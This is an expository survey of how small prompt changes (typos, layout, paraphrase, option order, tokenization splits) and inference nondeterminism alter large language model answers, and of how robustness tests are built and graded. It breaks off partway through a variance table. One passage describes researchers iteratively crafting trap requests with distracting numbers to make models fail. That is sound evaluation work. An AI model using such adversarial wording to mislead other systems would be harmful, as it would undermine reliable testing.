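# Robustness of Large Language Model Outputs to Small Prompt Changes, and Evaluation After Deployment

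## What a small prompt change is and why one test score is not enough

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Its answer depends on the exact wording of that text, so two requests that mean the same thing to a person can get different answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. This is a problem for testers because a test usually words each question in one way, while users will word it in hundreds of ways. The problem continues after release, when users make requests that no test included and the developer keeps changing the model.

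Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote five versions of the question of whether cats are mammals. The plain version is "Is it true that cats are mammals?" Another asks whether the statement is accurate "based on established facts", a third asks "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", and a fourth asks whether someone who denied it would be wrong. The right answer to all four is yes. The fifth stacks three negations, so the right answer is no. Gu and Chen built 50 such families of questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, run without its extended reasoning, got all five versions right in only half of them.

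The full test has 350 families covering seven kinds of logical question. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the plain versions correctly, and it answered every version correctly in 86.6% of the families. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also scored 98.9% on the plain versions, but it got only 60.3% of the families entirely right. A test that used only the plain wording would have rated the two models equal. Few people write triple negatives, though, and milder changes, such as recasting a question in the passive, lowered scores much less. Every model tested scored between 94% and 100% on those.

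A *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, the question, worked examples and any earlier conversation. The *system prompt* is the part that a product's developer writes and the user usually doesn't see. In a test, the *prompt template* is the fixed wording and layout into which each question goes. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model picks each next token (at 0 it picks the most probable one). A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and *accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right. Differences between percentages are measured in *percentage points*, so a fall from 80% to 72% is 8 points. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's answers, which is useful when they can't be scored against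 an answer key. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a web browser.

The system prompt deserves an example, because users tend to forget it is there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a 2026 experiment, started from a question posted on Mastodon: should someone who wants to wash a car walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) records that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the question under three system prompts. With a reasoning scheme called STAR as the whole system prompt, it said drive in 20 trials out of 20. With the same scheme embedded in two production-style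 prompts, it said drive in 6 of 20 and 0 of 20. This is one question and one model, and the added text was more than a small edit. Still, the user's own words were identical each time. (The 6 out of 20 also reflects run-to-run variation: the same prompt, sent again, need not bring the same answer.)

### The kinds of change

Researchers classify prompt changes in slightly different ways. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) uses seven categories. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates such edits, has a finer list that includes changing the register, adding filler text and reordering the information in a problem. Six groups cover most of the changes relevant here.

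| Kind of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Characters and spacing | A typo, two words run together, blank lines around the question |
| Layout | A dash in place of a colon, capitals, options marked 1–4 in place of A–D |
| Paraphrase | Near synonyms, a reordered sentence, a casual tone in place of a formal one |
| Added irrelevant context | The color of a couch, in a question about how to move it |
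| Order | The answer options, or the worked examples, in a different sequence |
| Translation | The question in another language, or translated out and back again |

Some of these changes affect models' answers more than others. Kamal and colleagues tested four families of open models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) at temperature 0 on six sets of questions. For each question, they measured the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed. Scores averaged 0.936 for near synonyms, 0.927 for spelling mistakes and 0.913 for paraphrases. The score was 0.808 for format changes and 0.407 for shuffled answer options. The last figure looks too low to take at face value, because a model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears. Even on questions with a fixed answer key, the figure was only 0.485, so part of the drop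 may come from how the answers were matched up after shuffling.

A prompt's layout can greatly affect accuracy even when its words stay the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports 30-point shifts in accuracy from changing only the separator between worked examples, and an earlier study of formatting found differences of up to 76 points.

Paraphrasing can change a prompt's words or its sentence structure. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested these changes separately on 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, substituting synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points on average, while restructuring sentences lowered them by 1.64. This seems to conflict with the stability under synonyms that Kamal and colleagues found, but they measured changed answers, while Kostić and colleagues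 measured lost accuracy and rewrote whole items, including the answer options.

### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

One of their sample items shows how hard it is to reword a question without changing its meaning. In the original, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, that option becomes "Ladder of necessities". A psychology student would probably still choose it, but "hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and knowing that name was a large part of what the question tested. Some of the 7.72 points may therefore reflect information lost in the rewording rather than the model's sensitivity to wording.

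A prompt variation can be treated as *meaning-preserving* if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criterion. Even a misplaced space can violate this criterion, as when an edit splits the phrase "greater than" in a question about quantities.

Other edits are just as small but change the task. Inserting "not" reverses a yes-or-no question. Changing milligrams to grams makes a safe dose dangerous, and changing the year can change who held an office. When an edit changes the correct answer, a model that repeats its old answer is wrong. A test that scores only whether answers stay the same would give full marks to a model that says yes to everything.

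Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured this second kind of failure. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a minimal edit, such as "couch" to "lamp", where the edit reverses the action that human raters prefer. The car-wash question works the same way: someone who only wants to buy a gift card there should walk. Their measure, selectivity, is

$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

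where $p_A$ is how often a model picks the cautious action (drive) when the hidden constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it picks that action after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that always says drive has a perfect $p_A$ and a selectivity of 0. All ten models tested kept the cautious action too often after the edit, in 12% to 39% of trials, against 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, yet it applied absent ones 18% of the time. So a steady answer is sometimes a sign that the model has not registered the edit.

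Instructions can also fall between the two kinds. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, kept the input fixed and changed the emphasis of the instruction, for instance by asking a model to look for either contradiction or support between two sentences. The correct label stays the same, but the instruction favors one answer, and the model's answers can shift toward it. It seems unfair to count all these shifts as fragility, since users partly want models to follow the emphasis of an instruction.

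Prompt changes also differ in whether someone chose the wording to make the model fail. Most are accidental, as when people mistype, write in a second language or paste text from somewhere else. An adversary searches for wording that causes a failure and can try thousands of versions. Researchers who search for failures are in much the same position. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote requests that cannot work, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters under water, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. They revised the requests in response to a model's answers and kept the ones that caused failures. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and failures were more common when a request contained more distracting numbers. Wu and colleagues say the set exposes weaknesses but does not estimate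 how often they occur in everyday use.

### The 2021 findings and the hope that scale would help

Concern about small prompt changes grew with *few-shot prompting*, in which the prompt contains a handful of worked examples and the model continues the pattern. A typical prompt lists a few film reviews, each marked Positive or Negative, and ends with an unmarked one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues tested such prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). On the version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Guessing would score about 50%. Part of the cause was that the model tended to repeat the last label in the prompt. After three positive examples and a final negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

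*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of the same four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the order, performance ranged from near chance to close to that of a model trained on the full data set. Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One that scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 51.6% with the next size down, and the ranking of orders for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 had almost no relation to the ranking for the 175-billion-parameter version (a correlation of 0.05). *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of example order with the effect of which examples are chosen, and also found no easy way to identify an order that works everywhere.

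Larger models gave more consistent scores on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their scatter, was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion version. But the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 when telling subjective sentences from objective ones. It was natural to hope that the next few generations would eliminate the remaining scatter, and Romanou and colleagues describe this as a common response to findings of fragility.

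Later results are mixed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases with an LLM judge, a second model and human annotators. They then compared each model's label on the original question with its most common label across all wordings. On school mathematics problems, these labels differed for 17.7% of questions with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 4.1% with the 32-billion-parameter model. Yet in the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters lost almost the same amount on MMLU, 9.7 and 9.4 points. This would be expected if the synonyms removed technical terms, because a larger model cannot recover a term that is no longer in the question.

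Some newer models seem stable under ordinary paraphrase. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5, gave the same verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 reworded pairs, though with only ten pairs the margin of error is about 20 points either way. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found that both models kept the same central meaning across five reformulations of questions about H5N1 bird flu, which is a looser standard than keeping every detail. We can't infer much from either result about the effects of layout, option order or long system prompts. I think the evidence is too limited to conclude that the problem is solved, or that it is unchanged since 2021.

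### Where one score stands in the life of a model

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as intended. Before release, the developer and sometimes outside testers run benchmarks and safety tests. The model is then deployed, meaning that people use it in a chat product or in software that other companies build. After deployment, the developer updates the model or its system prompt, other companies add their own prompts, and users find uses that the test writers did not have in mind.

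The accuracy figure in a release announcement usually comes from the testing stage. It measures how one version of the model answered one list of questions presented in one template. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that such a figure should be reported with its testing conditions, and they call for evaluations tied to a specific model version. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without those, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead would remain if the template changed.

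Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual results change. Faghih and colleagues tested a small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 16.9% on the original wording and also 16.9% when they took the most common result across paraphrases. Yet the label (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed for 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, correctly answered 38.3% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark as originally worded, but only 25.0% in every wording. The first figure may be good enough for comparing models on average, but someone who will ask a question once, in their own words, has more reason to care about the second.

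Anyone who relies on a test score has to ask how far it holds when the same questions are worded differently, and how far it holds once people are using the system, when they write their own requests and the model may have changed since the test.

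## How a small change in the prompt becomes a different answer

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a number, and the language model receives only these numbers. Two strings that look nearly identical to a person can therefore be different inputs to the model. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, the word "red" becomes 2266 with a space in front, 2296 with a space and a capital, and 7738 when capitalized at the start of a sentence. Nothing in the numbers marks these as the same word, so the model has to learn that during training.

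Some edits also change the number of tokens. In examples from *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), Llama-3's tokenizer keeps "Running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", and "RuNnInG" into five pieces. Gemma-2's tokenizer keeps "RUNNING" whole, so the same edit can change the tokens more for one model than for another. Typos have a similar effect. A tokenizer probably has no single token for "doctro", a misspelling of "doctor", so it splits the word into fragments. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that store many complete words tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces, because one wrong character turns a familiar token into an unfamiliar sequence.

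Spaces can also change a model's answer, even where they have no meaning. *TokDrift* (2025) added a space after every operator in Java programs, which doesn't change what the programs do. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 43.15% to 34.88%, the largest drop in the study.

These edits change the visible text as well as the tokens, so they can't show how much the token split matters by itself. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave models whole prompts split in unusual ways, such as "probable" split into "prob" and "able", with every character unchanged. On programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model wrote different programs for different splits of the same prompt, even at temperature 0, and solved some problems only under an unusual split. Only the split varied, so this is causal evidence that tokenization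 alone can change an answer. The model usually still recognized the task, though nobody had trained it specifically to treat the splits as equivalent.

### From tokens to a choice

The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions as well. Researchers call the intermediate vectors *hidden states*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

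$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At temperature 0 the model takes the token with the highest logit.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the temperature is 1. The formula then reduces to $p_A = 1/(1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)})$, so the probability of A depends only on the gap between the two logits. If an edit to the prompt moves the gap by 0.2 in B's favor, the change in $p_A$ depends on how large the gap was before.

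| Logits of A and B | Probability of A | Gap after the edit | New probability of A | Answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 0.525 | −0.1 | 0.475 | A becomes B |
| 4.9 and 1.9 | 0.953 | 2.8 | 0.943 | Still A |

The same edit reverses one answer and has no visible effect on the other. Whether an answer changes therefore doesn't show how much the edit affected the model internally.

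Above temperature 0, $p_A$ changes gradually with the gap, at a rate of $p_A(1-p_A)$. This rate is 0.25 for an even split and 0.045 when $p_A$ is 0.953. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt and found a matching pattern, with significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible variation near 0 or 1.

### One early token and a long answer

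The model generates an answer one token at a time, computing each token from the prompt and the tokens already chosen, so a different early token becomes part of the input for every token that follows.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The full 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. The prompt was the same every time, and the first split came from rounding in the arithmetic, but an edit to the prompt can also change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

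Longer answers contain more close choices. If an edit had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing each token, independently, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere, and a 10,000-token answer would almost certainly change. This is a concern for reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. A different text can still reach the same conclusion, or one that is also correct, as with the two birthplaces above.

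### What happens to an edit inside the model

The layers can shrink or enlarge the difference between two wordings. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differed only in the characters' names or the number format, such as "60%" and "60 percent". At temperature 0, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one in 28.8% to 45.1% of pairs. Changing the number format did more harm than changing the names in all three models.

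Han and colleagues then converted the hidden states at each layer into a provisional prediction and compared the predictions for the two wordings. In Mistral-7B, the difference at layer 4 was about 1.7 times as large in pairs where the answer flipped as in pairs where it stayed the same. By the last layer it was 9.9 times as large. This is only a correlation, but they also tested for causation by copying hidden states from the run with the original wording into the run with the edited one, one layer at a time, and checking whether the right answer came back. In Llama-3-8B it came back in 43 of 60 failures, so in those cases the altered states at a single layer were enough to cause the error. It came back in only 3 of 60 failures in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect of the edit seems to spread over many layers. An explanation that fits one model may therefore not fit another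 of about the same size.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a more general account. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the correct next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates how a function changes over a small step from its slope at the starting point:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0).$$

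The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the size of such a product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. This gives an approximate upper limit:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to a change in the hidden state, and the second is how far apart the two wordings are. Liu and Chu measured both in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The response weakened in later layers, but the limit still rose. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier, which pulls pictures of the same kind of object together.

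The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. A high upper limit doesn't guarantee a large change in the output. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the slope, the estimated change is zero, however far apart the states are. The approximation is also only reliable over small steps, and a distance of 70 may be too far. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven as well. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which caps any distance at 2, but evidently didn't do this for the language models. Part of the growth could come from hidden states getting longer in later layers.

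Training taught OLMo-2 to bring equivalent inputs closer together, though it didn't remove the difference, which is another reason to doubt that models simply push equivalent prompts apart. Jain and colleagues followed the model through its training and measured how far an unusual token split, or a set of typos, moved the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The average displacement shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Only a rescaling step separates that layer from the one before it.

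Liu and Chu's best evidence comes from replacing the hidden state for one wording with the hidden state for the other at a chosen layer, then letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed between the two wordings by 2.49 on average, which is about a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced this gap to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. The other models showed the same pattern. This shows that differences in the hidden states cause differences in the output, which is expected because the hidden states are the model's only route from prompt to answer. The experiment doesn't test the claim about pushing prompts apart.

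Their other results are correlational. Within each family, models with a higher upper limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family had only two or three models. In most models, the template also explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. But a template can raise the logits of all the answer letters by the same amount, which doesn't change the answer.

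Liu and Chu also found that typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Kamal and colleagues counted changed answers instead, and found models slightly more stable under spelling mistakes than under paraphrases. The two studies used different models and edits, but the logit example would lead us to expect this mismatch, since distance alone doesn't determine whether an edit reverses a close choice.

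### Internal changes behind an unchanged answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that don't show up in the answer. Their method hides words from the model in every possible combination and records the score of the correct answer each time. The score is $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. An *interaction* is the part of the score that appears only when a particular set of words is present together. For the words "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, it is

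$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

In one test question, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so a combination that had supported the correct answer now counted slightly against it.

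When two templates led to different answers, about half of the important interactions changed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, including 60% to 80% in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues plotted. The changes had either cancelled out or been too small to close the gap between the options. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this instability, and a further edit might reverse the answer.

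They turned this into a sensitivity score and applied it to 50 open models. The formula caps the score at 2, and the models ranged from 1.268 to 1.752. Even the lowest score corresponds to a typical interaction becoming about four and a half times larger or smaller. That seems too unstable for models that often answer consistently, so the scores may partly reflect the method. The interactions add up to the model's output score by definition, so the exact fit is not evidence that the model computes its answer from these combinations. Hiding words also creates inputs unlike normal text.

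Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models, in instruction-trained models, and in models that use all their parameters for every token rather than sending each token to a few specialized parts. These findings are correlational because the models can differ in other ways, although the instruction-trained models are further-trained versions of the base models they were compared with. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered sensitivity, and most of the improvement came with the first example. The model stayed the same in this comparison, so the evidence is causal for this measure of sensitivity.

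### Why high-scoring prompts vary less

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked at the wording of prompts instead of the inside of a model. They took 12,000 instructions and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, which made 132,000 prompts. A Qwen model answered them all, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction they calculated the mean score and the standard deviation across its 11 versions. The two were closely related:

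$$\text{mean} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2 = 0.70.$$

This is a correlation, though Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law. Some of it follows from arithmetic, because a single failure, whatever its cause, lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If all 11 versions score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one drops to 30, the mean falls to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. The design also adds other sources of variation. Some variants made the instruction deliberately vaguer, which can change the task. Each prompt got only one answer, so the effects of wording are hard to separate from run-to-run variation. The judge's instructions also required different scores for answers that differed only slightly.

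They then looked for words and phrases that were unusually common in instructions with high and stable scores, and found technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". This is also a correlation. Such terms may make a request clearer, or instructions that contain them may tend to describe easier tasks.

In one experiment, a program rewrote prompts for six kinds of task by adding technical terms and explicit directions, and the standard deviation of the scores fell for all six. For code, it fell from 12.96 to 7.73 and the mean rose from 77.17 to 83.22. For creative writing, a more open-ended task, the standard deviation fell from 9.13 to 4.28, but the mean also fell, from 78.85 to 72.55. But the rewriting often changed the request. In one example, "Write a python function to sort a list" became an instruction to implement QuickSort,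 with requirements for speed and empty lists, which removed most of the reasonable choices the original left to the programmer. Adding such detail is useful advice for writing prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to two wordings of the *same* request.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Before attributing a changed answer to a change in wording, a tester needs to know how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run again. Above temperature 0, some variation is expected because the model picks tokens at random. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes these picks repeatable. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't control small differences in the arithmetic, which can change answers even at temperature 0.

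Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same prompt that choose different words at the same point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two words' logits moved by about 0.12, which would be enough to reverse the close choice in the table above without any edit to the prompt.

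Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation, which is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations in parallel and adds the results in the order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. When He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. His explanation is that servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get two answers because of other people's requests. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, since they varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, all of which can change how the software does its sums.

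They tested 12 such configurations at temperature 0. With a common 16-bit number format called BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's outputs diverged on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. With the more precise 32-bit format, they diverged on only 2.2%. Accuracy changed little, with a standard deviation of about 1 point across the configurations. On a harder competition test, the standard deviation was 9 points with BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. That test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Still, a tester who ran it once could mistake the effect of a different server for the effect of a new prompt.

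Thinking Machines Lab's solution is *batch-invariant* inference, which keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work. Batch-invariant inference doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different type of GPU or with a new version of the software, and most users of a commercial model can't choose how the provider runs it.

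Testers can measure how much a model's answers vary without any change in wording by sending the unedited prompt many times under the same conditions as the edited ones. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time and B otherwise. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If the original and a paraphrase also disagree in 18% of cases, there is no sign that the wording had an effect. A tester who ran each prompt only once might still report the 18% as prompt sensitivity. The same check matters in safety tests, where a few extra failures can change the conclusion.

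Removing run-to-run variation doesn't make a model robust to rewording. With batch-invariant inference at temperature 0, a model with logits of 2.0 for answer A and 1.9 for answer B will output A every time. If a paraphrase shifts the gap by 0.2 in B's favor, the model will output B just as consistently.

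## How a robustness test is built and scored

A robustness test puts the same questions to a model in several wordings and compares the results. The tester chooses the questions, writes variants of each one, checks that the correct answer hasn't changed, runs the model, grades the replies and summarizes the grades. A mistake at any step can look like prompt sensitivity. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested five versions of the instructions for MMLU questions. Across four of them, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the overall score. The fifth version left out the request to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit before they reached an answer. If that version had been kept and those replies marked wrong, wording would have accounted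 for 70% of the uncertainty.

The choice of questions limits what a test can detect. If a model gets almost every question right, or almost every one wrong, few of its answers are borderline enough for a small prompt change to alter them. The original wording of a well-known benchmark may also have been in the model's training data, so a lower score on a paraphrase could mean that the model no longer has familiar wording to rely on.

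### Writing the variants

The simplest method is a program that edits text by rule, such as by swapping letters or adding blank lines. The edits are easy to make and repeat, and the tester knows exactly what changed. But the rules don't account for the text's meaning, so an edit can damage something essential. Romanou and colleagues found this when they applied Brittlebench to HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs. When edits split words in the prompt, models copied the splits into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs failed. Word-level edits of this sort cut the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The drop is a real failure, but it isn't good evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

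Back-translation means translating a question into another language and then back again. The result usually reads naturally, but the tester has little control over it. A plain sentence may come back unchanged, and an everyday word may replace a technical term, which would remove information as "Ladder of necessities" did.

In many recent tests, a language model writes the paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) had a model reword each of nearly 54,000 benchmark questions five times, with an instruction to avoid negations. The model refused only 31 questions, mostly because of explicit content. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a stricter instruction to keep all numbers, names and requirements and not to answer the question.

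A paraphrasing model can also make the questions easier. When GPT-4o reworded questions freely for Brittlebench, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 43.5% to 46.7%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have replaced unusual phrasing with standard phrasing, or that models may perform better on model-written text. Either way, a small drop in accuracy under machine paraphrase doesn't guarantee a small drop when people reword the questions.

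Behavioral test suites start from a list of things a model should be able to do. They became popular with CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing. A CheckList suite is a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names or typos, and each column is one of three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers. The pattern "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all of which a sentiment classifier should mark as negative.
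- An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the output alone, such as a typo or a different city in a complaint to an airline.
- A *directional test* makes an edit that should move the output a certain way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Swapping two neighboring letters changed the prediction in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases, and changing a place name did so in 7.0% to 20.8%. They also tested two research models with over 92% accuracy on a standard benchmark. Both misclassified most neutral sentences containing "not", such as "This aircraft is not private".

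Invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key, so a tester can run them on any text users have written. However, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer before and after the change. Sentences generated from templates tend to be short and artificial, and a test suite covers only the abilities its writers thought of.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases in three steps. They first discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, because these barely changed the wording. GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the paraphrases, then judged whether each one asked for exactly the same information as the original. Finally, a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that the two questions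 were the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the data set.

For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues checked the four edits most likely to damage a question: typos, deleting common words such as "of", joining words and splitting them. GPT-5 compared 2,400 edited questions with their originals and judged that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The five that didn't involved logical or mathematical expressions. Three experts labeled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 matched their labels 94% of the time. In a separate check of the paraphrases, about 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

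A variant can pass this check and still be unlike anything a user would type. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's.

Even when faults are rare, a question with more variants is more likely to have at least one faulty one. If 2% of variants change the original question's meaning, a question with ten variants has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Such faults have little effect on an average score, but they matter a lot for a measure that requires the model to be right on every variant.

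### Running and grading

The tester has to keep everything except the wording the same, including the model version, the settings and the grading. An LLM judge's instructions are also a prompt, so they have to stay the same too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of two models, even when the rewording isn't meant to change the grading standard.

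Judges' scores also vary when the replies stay the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge on the same replies moved the total score by only about a point, but it changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. A tester therefore needs to rerun both the model and the judge on unchanged inputs.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings, and a right answer counts as 1.

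| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 56% | 0.109 on average |
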